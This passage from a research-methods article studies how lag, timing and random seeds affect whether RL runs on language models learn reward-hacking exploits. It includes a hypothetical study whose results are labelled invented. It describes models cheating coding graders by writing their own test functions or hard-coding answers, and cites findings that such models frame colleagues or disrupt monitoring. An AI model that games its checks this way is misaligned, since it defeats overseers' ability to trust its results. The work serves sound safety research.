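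A recipe can list a clipping range and still not correct for stale rollouts. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) describes a common setup in which the trainer recomputes the "old" probabilities at the start of each update. With one update per batch, the two policies in the ratio are then identical, so ρ is 1 for every token however stale the rollout is. In the logs of all 21 of Pan's runs with this setup and a lagging sampler, clipping never acted on any token. Readers can check such a recipe by logging the ratio against the probabilities that the inference engine recorded at sampling.

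### How lag slows amplification

A toy model shows how lag can delay an exploit that a run has already discovered. Let h(t) be the share of rollouts that use the exploit at step t, and let k be the lag in updates:

h(t+1) = h(t) + 0.3·h(t−k)

Each update raises the share by 30% of what it was when the old policy sampled the rollouts. With no lag, the share grows by 30% per step. With a lag of k steps, it eventually grows by a constant factor λ per step. Substituting h(t) = λ^t for the share at step t gives λ^k(λ − 1) = 0.3. Growing from 0.1% to 50%, a factor of 500, takes about ln 500 / ln λ steps.

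| Lag k | Growth per step | Steps from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 24 |
| 1 | 24.2% | 29 |
| 4 | 16.4% | 41 |

A lag of four updates delays onset by 17 steps because each update uses an outdated, lower share. The relative delay is much smaller for slow exploits. With a factor of 0.02 instead of 0.3, growth takes 314 steps without lag and 338 with a lag of four, an increase of 8%.

The model leaves out importance weighting and saturation, which must slow growth as the share approaches 100%. If the exploit depends on one token, full weighting would multiply the stale share by h(t)/h(t−k) and restore growth of 30% per step on average. Truncating the weights at 2 would come close, taking about 28 steps with a lag of four. Clipping could make growth slower than in the table, because it removes the gradient from stale hits whenever the exploit's share has grown by more than 20% since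 the rollout.

The model also does not cover whether a run discovers a rare exploit. A policy a few updates old usually has almost the same chance of sampling the exploit as the current one, so a short lag should barely change the number of runs that ever find it.

### How much lag training tolerates

Fu and colleagues varied the maximum staleness in AReaL while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared standard PPO with a decoupled version that uses two older policies, computing the importance weight from the one that sampled the rollout and centering the clipping range on the more recent one. The table shows scores on 2024 competition problems.

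| Maximum staleness (training steps) | Standard PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the decoupled version of PPO, a staleness of up to eight steps lowered the score only slightly. Standard PPO scored 23.3 at a staleness of four, which is odd because runs with far staler rollouts did better. Fu and colleagues ran each setting once, all with the same seed, so we can't tell whether that run was unlucky or standard PPO has a real weakness at that staleness.

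Other groups report that training tolerates much longer lags. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with importance weights truncated at 5. Generating rollouts for 8 or 16 updates at once did not change what the model learned from a given number of rollouts. Learning was slower and unstable with 32 updates, and training diverged with 64. The maximum lag is a poor measure of how stale a batch is. Some tokens used in their asynchronous system were almost 50 updates old, but by a measure based on the importance weights, its data was about as fresh as with 8 updates per round.

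Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 100 updates, with three data seeds. When the sampler received new weights every 96 updates, final accuracy was 10% to 28% without correction and 76% to 79% with importance ratios truncated at 2. When it received them every 64 updates, even the uncorrected runs reached 74% to 78%. These tests had severe lag but were short, so the sampler received new weights only once in each run. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that doesn't use these importance ratios. The method's accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval grew from 8 to 128 updates.

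Piché and colleagues also say that an earlier study, *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that methods designed for fixed datasets tolerate stale data better than policy gradient methods do.

The learning rate affects how much lag is safe, because it determines how far the policy moves before the sampler gets new weights. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters at three synchronization intervals S and four learning rates η, without adding a correction for staleness. Every run with S × η of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore halved the largest safe learning rate among those tested.

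The collapses seemed to depend on the settings rather than the seed. At an interval of 32, three seeds of the larger model collapsed at the same recorded time for each learning rate. However, Song and colleagues recorded these times only when the sampler received new weights, so two seeds could have collapsed up to 31 updates apart and still shared a recorded time. The threshold also depends on the recipe. Piché and colleagues' run with 32 updates per round was unstable but did not diverge, although its equivalent product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the level at which the Llama models collapsed.

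It is less clear whether more lag makes training collapse sooner. Song and colleagues found that when training collapsed depended on the learning rate but not on the interval. *GAC* (2026), however, reports collapses near steps 220, 150 and 130 for lags of 8, 16 and 32, and none in synchronous training.

Lag may also make a run more sensitive to chance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain that stale rollouts produce a few very large importance weights, so a small number of rollouts dominate each update. If one of those rollouts contains an exploit, it could affect the update more than it would in synchronous training. Their method lowers the learning rate when a few rollouts dominate, and they report stable training with a lag of 128 updates.

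All these experiments measured reward or accuracy. No published experiment appears to have varied staleness and tracked reward hacking, so the effect of staleness on exploits can only be inferred from the toy model and the weighting formulas. Accuracy is not a good substitute for tracking reward hacking, because runs with similar scores can behave differently.

### The race to finish

Suppose the trainer starts an update as soon as 256 rollouts are ready. If another program briefly slows a machine, a rollout can finish a millisecond too late for the current batch and go into the next one, which slightly changes both updates. Like a GPU rounding error, this small difference soon causes the run to generate different rollouts.

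GRPO computes each rollout's advantage from the rewards of its whole group, so a short exploit that finishes in seconds may be held for minutes until a long, legitimate attempt at the same problem finishes. Unless the program drops late rollouts, the exploit reaches the trainer only after the slowest rollout in its group is done.

Asynchronous training also favors short rollouts, and this bias is the same in every run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short rollouts finish first and dominate the early batches. Its developers can discard some of these short rollouts, and they limit how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model could learn a false connection between length and reward from such batches. In that system, generation starts well before the first update so that long rollouts have time to finish, and each batch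 combines rollouts of all lengths.

Some training programs keep only the fastest rollouts. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a synchronous system that starts 25% more rollouts per prompt than it needs and keeps the first to finish, leaving prompts with long answers for separate rounds. This could reinforce a short exploit more strongly. Suppose the system starts 20 rollouts on a problem, and one succeeds with a quick exploit while five solve the problem honestly. If the system keeps all 20, each success has an advantage of about 1.5. If it keeps only the first 16 and the four it drops are honest solutions, the exploit and the remaining honest solution each have an advantage of about 2.6.

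Tool calls, such as querying a search engine, compiling a program or running tests, add more variation because their response times differ between attempts. A delay can move a rollout to a later batch or make it old enough for the system to discard. A timeout can also change the reward. If each tool call has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its time limit and one timeout makes the rollout fail, an honest solution with 50 calls fails for this reason 4.9% of the time, while an exploit with two calls fails only 0.2% of the time.

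A deadline can even add decisions the model never made to the training data. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model solves a problem and then reviews its solution. Once enough rollouts have finished the review, the program records the unfinished ones as if the model had decided to keep its first answer, and assigns rewards on that basis. The speed of the machines therefore helps determine which rollouts get these filled-in decisions.

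Since slow rollouts tend to be both long and stale, comparing fresh and stale rollouts in a log doesn't measure the effect of lag. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh rollouts passed, compared with 55.6% of those one update old. The stale ones were 47% longer at the median, and among problems of similar difficulty the gap in pass rate shrank to less than 0.6 points. Comparing exploit rates would have the same problem, because if exploits are short, they will be more common among fresh rollouts even if lag has no influence on hacking. The comparison also doesn't show how training on these rollouts affects the policy.

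Hardware can change the average lag even when the algorithm and settings stay the same. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Cleanba* by training game-playing agents with IMPALA, an older asynchronous algorithm. They ran ten seeds with normal timing and ten with a one-second pause after each update. During a stretch of 240 moves, the policy changed 12 to 13 times with normal timing but about once with the pause, and the learning curves were clearly different. The experiment deliberately exaggerated the effect and used one game, but it shows why two laboratories with the same settings and different machines may not be running the same experiment.

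### Logging and replaying the race

To repeat an asynchronous run exactly, the experimenter has to record what the clock decided. For each rollout, the log needs:

- a permanent identifier for the prompt and the sample, with its random seed
- the token positions at which the policy's weights changed, with the version numbers
- every tool response, timeout and grade
- the update that used the rollout and its place in the batch, or the reason the program discarded it

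In a replay, the trainer waits for the rollouts recorded for each batch, even if others are ready. The inference engine changes weights at the recorded token positions, and the program returns the recorded tool responses instead of calling the tools again. Apart from the tool responses, the log for a run with 76,800 rollouts takes less than 8 megabytes at 100 bytes per rollout. The replay also needs a deterministic update, and it needs batch-invariant kernels because each rollout will run alongside different ones than in the original run.

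Rollout seeds must not depend on timing either. They should include the number of times the prompt has been visited instead of the step number, because a delay can change the step number. *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (2020) solved a similar problem in game-playing agents by attaching a seed to each observation, so the random draw was the same whichever worker processed it.

Replaying a run's recorded timing can reproduce the run, but it can't hold the timing fixed while the experimenter changes something else. If the experimenter changes the seed used to sample rollouts, a rollout that had 5,000 tokens may end after 800, and a weight change recorded at token 3,000 can't be replayed. The experimenter can instead use a simulated clock, which calculates each finishing time from the rollout's length plus a random delay drawn from a separate random stream. The trainer takes rollouts in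 the simulated order and waits whenever a real machine is behind. Timing then becomes a source of randomness with its own seed, but the waiting removes some of the speed that asynchronous training was meant to provide.

Cleanba removes the race but keeps a one-update lag. Its queues hold only one item, so neither side can get ahead, and from the third iteration on the trainer always learns from rollouts of the second-latest policy. Comparing Cleanba runs with synchronous ones would measure the effect of this lag alone. Comparing them with ordinary asynchronous runs that have the same average lag would measure the effect of the race, including its bias towards short rollouts.

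### Two seeds at the UK AI Security Institute

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat on programming tasks also misbehave in unrelated situations. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute used open models and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. To save time, they trained asynchronously, one step off-policy, so the model generated the next batch during the current update.

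In the main runs with repeated seeds, the researchers first trained four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described three exploits. The models then practiced on programming problems where all three exploits worked, but the prompt didn't mention them. Each model was run with two seeds. The two Olmo models learned to hack under both seeds, and the two GPT-OSS models did so under neither. This agreement between seeds suggests that the model mattered more than luck, but two runs per model are too few to estimate the odds precisely. For example, a model that learned to hack in 70% of runs would do so under both seeds about half the time.

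The hacking models' behavior elsewhere varied more across seeds. The table shows the share of misaligned responses on two tests, one on framing a colleague and one on disrupting a monitoring system, and the average over all six tests.

| Model and seed | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
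| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Neither seed was consistently worse. For both models, seed 1 did worse on the first test and seed 2 did worse on the second. In another set of runs, where a configuration error also put descriptions of the exploits into the prompt, the smaller model framed a colleague 44% of the time with seed 1 and 71% with seed 2.

Both seeds had the same one-step lag, so lag alone can't explain any of these differences. It might have magnified differences that began with sampling or the adapter's starting weights, but testing this would require running the same recipe both synchronously and asynchronously, with several seeds for each. Timing could also have differed between the seeds, through tool delays for example, but so could every other source of randomness. Golechha and colleagues also picked each model's checkpoint by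 hand, just after hacking peaked, so part of the gap may reflect how far each run had progressed.

In several long runs, the reward fell to almost zero after the model had learned to hack, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation. Stale rollouts may have made training unstable, though a lag of one step did almost no harm in AReaL.

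## Designing and reading an experiment on one exploit

Suppose a team wants to know whether prompt order, rollout sampling or an adapter's starting weights determine whether a run learns a particular exploit. This study is hypothetical and its results are invented, but the costs and most of the pitfalls come from published experiments. The runs are synchronous and use deterministic kernels, so arrival order and GPU rounding don't vary. Each of the three sources has its own random stream.

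### A known loophole and an automatic detector

The team borrows the environment from most of Deng and colleagues' runs, in which a model can pass a coding problem by writing its own test function. A program can detect this exploit by running the model's test function on a placeholder that always returns 0 and on a correct reference solution, then flagging the function if it accepts the placeholder or rejects the reference. Because the study needs hundreds of runs, the team uses the smaller of Deng and colleagues' two models, which takes about 13 GPU-hours per run.

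The starting model should not have already learned to cheat. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two models that predate the routine use of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so that any cheating comes from the training under study.

The experiment also has to measure one specific exploit. Models that learned to override the grader in *Countdown-Code* later hard-coded the answers to visible tests on a different benchmark. A detector for one exploit would miss the other, and a general "hacking score" would combine the two even though chance may affect them differently.

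A run that doesn't hack may have failed to learn the task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on short Python problems that show one test and hide the rest. They counted a run as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all tests by more than 30 percentage points. Without a penalty for cheating, seven of ten runs hacked. Two others stopped passing any tests, so their gap was zero and this rule alone would have counted them as honest. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a separate category, collapse, for runs that pass the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. The remaining run counts as honest, but it passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and fully solved none, so in effect it broke down too, and none of the ten runs learned the task.

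### Pilot runs

If every run hacks or none does, the outcome has no variance to divide among the sources of randomness. Training collapse followed this pattern in Song and colleagues' experiments, where all three seeds collapsed at the higher learning rates and none did at the four lowest. Running more seeds at any of those learning rates would probably have shown little about chance.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that hack, and it is largest when p is one half. The team adjusts p through the number of vulnerable problems. On the other problems, the grader ignores the model's own tests. The pilot results are invented:

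| Vulnerable problems (of 992) | Runs that hacked |
|---|---|
| 300 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | 10 of 20 |
| 30 | 1 of 10 |

The team chooses 100. With 10 of 20 runs hacking, the 95% confidence interval for p is 27% to 73%. At either end of that interval, the variance is still 79% of its maximum, so the team doesn't need a more precise estimate. The team redraws all three sources for every pilot run. If the pilots shared one adapter seed, the rate of one half might hold only for that adapter. The team leaves the pilots out of the main analysis because it chose this setting based on their results.

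How the team reaches a rate of one half affects what the study measures. If every run eventually hacks, stopping at the median onset also gives a rate of one half, but the study then measures how fast the exploit spreads, not whether it appears. The team therefore logs the first rewarded exploit in each pilot. At the chosen setting, 14 of the 20 runs had one and 10 of those reached onset, so chance affects both discovery and amplification. If all 20 runs had discovered the exploit, the study could have measured only amplification.

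### A fixed horizon, and runs without onset

Every run lasts 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues recommend running game-playing agents for a fixed number of steps, because a fixed number of episodes gives some agents far more experience than others. A time limit would cause a similar problem here, since runs with short outputs would complete more updates.

Each training step includes only one or two vulnerable problems, which is too few to measure how often the policy uses the exploit. So the team tests the policy every ten steps on 50 vulnerable problems outside the training set, using a separate random stream. The team counts onset as the first test in which at least half of the rollouts use the exploit.

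Suppose that five of ten runs reach onset at steps 90, 110, 120, 150 and 180, and the other five have not by step 200, the last step. Deng and colleagues record a missing onset as the last step, which would give an average of 165 and make the last five runs look identical. Leaving those runs out would give 130. Neither number is the average onset, because those five runs might hack at step 210 or never.

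The team records these runs as censored, meaning that onset comes after step 200 if it comes at all. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, then estimates the share of runs without onset by step t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…

Each factor stands for one step at which onsets occurred, with d the number of onsets and n the number of runs still under observation without one. Suppose a hardware failure ended one of the five runs without onset at step 140. The estimate at step 200 is then

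9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 ≈ 0.47

so about 53% of runs hack by step 200. Counting the interrupted run as honest would give 50%, and discarding it would give 56%.

The method assumes that an interrupted run would have gone on to hack as often as the others. That isn't true of a collapsed run, whose policy no longer writes working programs, so the team treats collapse as a separate outcome and reports it next to the hacking rate.

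Continuing some of the runs that had no onset shows whether 200 steps are enough. Jiang and colleagues did this with runs that penalized solutions flagged as cheating by a simple text-based detector. About 5% of passing solutions were cheats in the first 120 steps and about 20% in the next 120, although they continued only seven of the 17 runs. They could continue training as before because their learning rate was constant. If the rate has already fallen close to zero, continuing means raising it, which changes the recipe.

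### What each layout costs

An experimenter can let one source of randomness vary while fixing the others, share one source between paired runs, or combine several values of two or more sources. These designs measure different things and require different amounts of compute.

| Layout | Runs | Result | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free one source, fix the others at one setting | 20 | Whether the source can change the outcome there | No share |
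| Change one source within each of 40 pairs | 80 | Its total share | About ±0.3 |
| Share one source within each of 40 pairs | 80 | Its first-order share | ±0.31 |
| Share one source within each of 100 pairs | 200 | Its first-order share | ±0.20 |
| Combine 12 values of each of three sources | 144 | All three first-order shares | See below |

For shared sources, precision depends on how well the team can estimate the correlation between paired runs. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of estimates from n pairs fall within about ±1.96/√n, which is ±0.31 for 40 pairs and ±0.20 for 100. The team would need about 190 pairs to detect a true share of 0.2 in four out of five experiments. That is 380 runs for one source, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours.

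The combined layout needs fewer runs because each run provides information about all three sources. The team draws 12 shuffles, 12 rollout seeds and 12 adapter seeds. It runs every shuffle with every rollout seed, for 144 runs, and assigns the adapters in a Latin square, so that each one occurs once with every shuffle and once with every rollout seed. Each shuffle's average then covers all 12 rollout seeds and all 12 adapters. If a source has no first-order share, its estimate stays below about 0.07 in 95% of such experiments. If its true share is 0.2 and the other sources have almost none, the experiment detects it about nine times in ten. The same 144 runs arranged as 72 pairs would detect it about half the time and would test only one source.

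In the invented results, 72 of the 144 runs hack. The estimated first-order shares are 0.03 for prompt order, 0.01 for the adapter and −0.02 for the rollout seed, so no source has a clear effect on its own. This was almost inevitable for the rollout seed, because changing the prompt order or adapter soon leads to different rollouts even under the same seed.

The square cannot measure total shares, because no two of its runs differ in just one source. For each source, the team repeats 40 of the runs with only that source changed. The outcome reverses in 19 of 40 pairs for the rollout seed, 18 for prompt order and 16 for the adapter. Dividing these rates by 2p(1 − p) = 0.5 gives total shares of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, each uncertain by about 0.3. Changing any one of the three often reverses the outcome, but the uncertainties are too large to rank them. The square and the repeats together take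 264 runs, or about 3,500 GPU-hours.

Comparisons between small groups are easy to overrate. If 8 of 10 runs hack under one shuffle and 3 of 10 under another, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. Detecting a true difference this large four times in five would take nearly 20 runs per shuffle. The p-value can also depend heavily on the choice of outcome. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, seven of ten runs hacked without a penalty and two of ten hacked with a penalty, which again gives p ≈ 0.07. If the outcome is instead whether a run stayed honest, the counts are one of ten without a penalty and seven of ten with a penalty, and p is about 0.02. One of the two runs that hacked despite the penalty had a gap of 33 points, just above the threshold of 30. The team should therefore set its outcome and threshold before the main runs.

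An experimenter can also use the same rollouts in every run being compared. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of one language model on identical stored rollouts, with the same random rewards and the same adapter starting weights, and repeated this 16 times. Since the rollouts were fixed, differences between the checkpoints could not come from what each one sampled. They used this design to compare checkpoints, but it would also suit a study of chance. Training on the same stored rollouts with different adapter seeds would show how much an adapter's starting weights matter apart from their effect on later sampling.

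### Forks: when the outcome becomes settled

The invented results don't show when a run's outcome becomes settled. To find out, the team can fork runs by restarting copies from a saved checkpoint with new random streams. Let q(t) be the chance that a run will hack by step 200, given its complete state at step t. If all eight forks from a checkpoint hack by step 200, q(t) is probably close to 1 at that checkpoint, but if only four do, the outcome is not yet settled.

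Averaged over runs, q(t) equals p, the overall chance of hacking. The law of total variance gives

p(1 − p) = Var(q(t)) + E[q(t)(1 − q(t))]

The last term is the variance that remains open after step t. The share of the outcome settled by step t is therefore

Var(q(t)) / [p(1 − p)]

This is the first-order share of everything that happened up to step t. It may be above 0 at step 0, because the starting weights can determine some of the outcome, and it reaches 1 at the end of the run. It equals the correlation between the outcomes of two forks of the same run made at step t, so two forks from each of many runs are enough for a rough estimate.

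With few forks, the share looks too large. Even if q(t) were exactly one half for every run, some runs would have two hacking forks out of eight and others six. Let q̂ be the share of a run's m forks that hack, and s² the variance of q̂ between runs. An unbiased estimate is

Var(q(t)) ≈ s² − average of q̂(1 − q̂)/(m − 1)

In the invented study, the team picks ten of the 144 runs at random and makes eight forks from each at steps 20, 60 and 120. The forks draw new rollouts and reshuffle the remaining prompts.

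| Fork step | Hacking forks out of 8, for each of ten runs | Share settled, uncorrected | Share settled, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 14% | 1% |
| 60 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 54% | 47% |
| 120 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 6, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 93% | 91% |

At step 20, s² is 0.0347 and the correction is 0.0313. The remaining 0.0035 is about 1% of p(1 − p) = 0.25, so almost nothing is settled by then. Without the correction, the share would be about 14%. Nearly half of the outcome is settled between steps 20 and 60, and almost as much between steps 60 and 120. With only ten runs, the figure for step 60 could easily be off by 20 percentage points or more.

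The ten runs must be a random sample. If the team forked only runs that later hacked, their average q(t) would be above p, and the formula would no longer give the share settled. If the forks kept the original prompt order, that order would count as part of the state, and the outcome might look settled earlier. Comparing forks that change only the rollouts with forks that change only the remaining prompt order would show which of the two still affects the outcome at a given step.

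Forks also help with a single run. If 6 of 20 forks from step 30 hack but 17 of 20 from step 40 do, something in those ten steps made the exploit much more likely, and the team can search the rollouts from those steps for the cause.

### Precedents for forking

The design comes from supervised learning. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and random image alterations. They averaged the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points at every proportion, they counted training as stable from step k on. Most networks were unstable at the start. A small one, ResNet-20, became stable after 3% of training, and a larger one, ResNet-50, after 20%.

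Late copies have less training left to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues ruled this out on two smaller networks by giving every copy a full-length training run, whatever its starting step, and got indistinguishable results. The hypothetical study needs a similar check. A fork from step 180 has only 20 steps left to find the exploit, so a q(t) near zero may only reflect the lack of time. Running some late forks for another 200 steps would show whether it does.

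In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made one tiny change to one of two copies of a network, then trained both with identical data and noise. Changing one weight early in training made the networks end up measurably different, but the same change later did not. This design tests whether one disturbance at step t can separate two runs, while redrawing all the randomness after step t tests whether the outcome is still undecided at that step. Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialized ones, although further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

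Sensitivity need not fall steadily during training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, disturbed checkpoints of a small language model, then trained the disturbed and original copies on the same batches. With one seed, the model was very sensitive at step 2,000 and stable at step 4,000. With two others, the most sensitive checkpoints they selected were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. Forking one run at one step could therefore give a misleading estimate of the training recipe's sensitivity.

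These studies measure how far two networks drift apart, not whether a particular event happens, and their training data doesn't depend on the model. Reinforcement learning on language models offers only partial precedents. The opening experiment, which forked a run at step 150, measured how often a model disclosed its failures rather than an exploit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) restarted GRPO from steps 50 and 105 of runs that had used other rewards. In two of three cases the later start reached nearly the same accuracy, and in the third it peaked at 0.139 and fell to 0.129. There seems to have been one continuation per checkpoint, so the results show whether a model could still learn but not how much its future depended on chance. No published study appears to have estimated q(t) for an exploit.

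*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses the word "fork" differently. It returns a coding agent to an earlier turn of one task, tries another action and compares the rewards. The comparison estimates which action helped solve that task, not which rollout changed the course of training.

### What a checkpoint must contain

Many training programs save only the model's weights, which is enough to use the model but not to fork the run. A complete checkpoint contains:

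- all trained weights, including adapters and any value network
- the optimizer's running averages and step count, and the position in the learning rate schedule
- the state of every random stream, or the seeds and counters that determine it
- the remaining prompt order and the number of visits to each prompt
- anything that changes during training, such as a reference model, reward statistics or the difficulty estimates behind an adaptive curriculum
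- in asynchronous training, queued and unfinished rollouts, with the policy version behind each segment

Liu and colleagues found that disturbing the optimizer's state (AdamW's running average of the gradients, or of their squares) made two runs diverge about as much as disturbing the weights did. Losing the averages is worse than a small disturbance, because a newly started AdamW moves almost every weight by the full learning rate on its first step, regardless of the size of its gradient. Forks started without the saved averages would all take this step, which the original run never took, so their outcomes would not show how the original run could have continued.

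A simple test of the checkpoint is to restart from it with nothing changed. The copy must end with the same weight hash as the original run. If it doesn't, something is missing from the checkpoint.

### The deletion test

Suppose one of the invented runs hacked, and the first rewarded exploit in its log is at step 31. That rollout may have started the hacking. To test this, the team can repeat the run up to step 31, leave that rollout out of the update, and see whether onset still follows.

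Repeating the run once without the rollout proves little, because any change at step 31 soon leads to different rollouts. If the chance of hacking after step 31 is 50% with or without the rollout, half of these tests will end without hacking and seem to show that the rollout was decisive. The team picked the original run because it hacked, so it can't serve as the comparison, and the experiment needs new continuations both with and without the rollout.

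The team therefore applies the update at step 31 once with the rollout and once without it, and starts 20 continuations from each with new random streams. In the invented results, 16 of 20 hack with the rollout and 7 of 20 without it (Fisher's p ≈ 0.01). The rollout raised the chance of hacking from roughly 35% to 80%, but it was not necessary, because in seven continuations without it the exploit first appeared in a later rollout. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a drop from 75% to 60%, would take about 150 continuations on each side.

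"Leaving out" a rollout can mean several things in GRPO, because its reward also affects the advantages of the rest of its group. Suppose one of 16 rollouts used the exploit and five others solved the problem honestly. If the exploit is rewarded, each of the six successes has an advantage of 1.29. If the team sets the exploit's reward to zero, the advantage of each honest solution rises to 1.48, so the change also reinforces the honest solutions more strongly. To separate the two effects, the team can keep the other advantages at their original values and remove only the exploit's own contribution.

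*D'BEAST* (2026) makes a related distinction for simulated driving agents whose whole policy is a table of values. It replays the logged updates with either the bad experiences deleted or only their penalties removed. Replaying the full log reproduces the trained table exactly. Replay takes much less compute than running new continuations, but it keeps all later experience fixed, so it leaves out any effect of the deletion on what the agent would have tried next. That effect may be the most important one for a rare exploit in a language model.

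Both sides of the comparison need the same amount of training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an algorithm that checks whether learning from an experience would lead to hacking. An early version trained a copy of the current policy on the experience and compared the two. The copy was sometimes better at honest behaviour only because it had trained for longer. The algorithm also sometimes missed a second hacking experience in an episode after removing the first. The deletion test can fail in a similar way if several exploits arrive close together, because removing any one of them may change nothing even though removing all of them would prevent onset.

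*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) provides another reason to test joint deletions. It scores each record by its influence on a single update and filters out those that seem harmful. Removing every record with a negative score often worked less well than removing only some, probably because the influence of a group of records isn't the sum of their individual influences. As a control, it also removes a similar share of records at random. The equivalent control in the hypothetical study is to delete a random honest success from step 31. If that lowers the hacking rate as much as deleting the exploit rollout does, the exploit rollout had no special role.

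*RL-IF* (2026) extends this kind of scoring from one update to several rounds of training. It is designed to estimate how leaving out a piece of rollout data would change later training, which is close to what the deletion test measures. Such scores could help choose which rollouts to delete, but running fresh continuations is still the direct check.

### Common errors and how to notice them

A single seed often controls more than its name suggests. For *WinDOM* (2026), a project on models that operate software, researchers started three GRPO runs from byte-identical checkpoints and tested the results deterministically. They attribute all the variation to whatever the trainer's seed controls, which is correct but doesn't separate the shuffle from the sampling. The logs of the first step reveal the problem. With exact kernels and an ordinary adapter, two runs should compare as follows:

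| Only difference | Prompts at step 1 | Rollouts at step 1 | Weights after step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Same |
| Adapter seed | Same | Same | Different |
| Rollout seed | Same | Different | Different |
| Prompt order | Different | Different | Different |

If a new rollout seed also changes the prompts, it controls two sources.

Leftover kernel noise can make every source look important. For example, if changing the shuffle reverses the outcome in 45% of pairs, but repeating a run with nothing changed does so just as often, the shuffle has no visible effect beyond the noise. The team therefore repeats ten runs unchanged and requires every repeat to match bit for bit. Similar total shares for all sources don't prove that noise remains, because they also occur in bit-exact runs when any small change leads to new rollouts.

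A lucky seed is harder to notice when it stays fixed throughout a study, because every result looks consistent. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports scores on three tests that averaged 64%, 73% and 72% across three GRPO seeds. The best seed scored 72%, 80% and 80%. If an experimenter had kept that seed's adapter and shuffle and varied only the rollouts, the conclusions might have applied only to an unusually good combination. Repeating part of the study with a different fixed adapter and shuffle would expose this.

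Average scores can hide both the exploit and the differences between runs. Jiang and colleagues' seven hacking runs passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of problems but passed all tests on only 1.7%, so their training reward was high. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) shows two seeds whose training rewards were almost identical but whose validation results diverged partway through. Liu and colleagues found that a tiny disturbance changed 28 of 200 answers while accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

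An average over runs can mislead in the same way. In one of Mao and colleagues' groups, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs. One run had gone from 13.5% to 80%, and the other 15 had gained less than half a point on average. If a result occurs in one run out of 16, an experiment with three seeds has about an 82% chance of missing it. Plotting the exploit rate of every run separately shows whether most runs changed a little or a few changed a lot.
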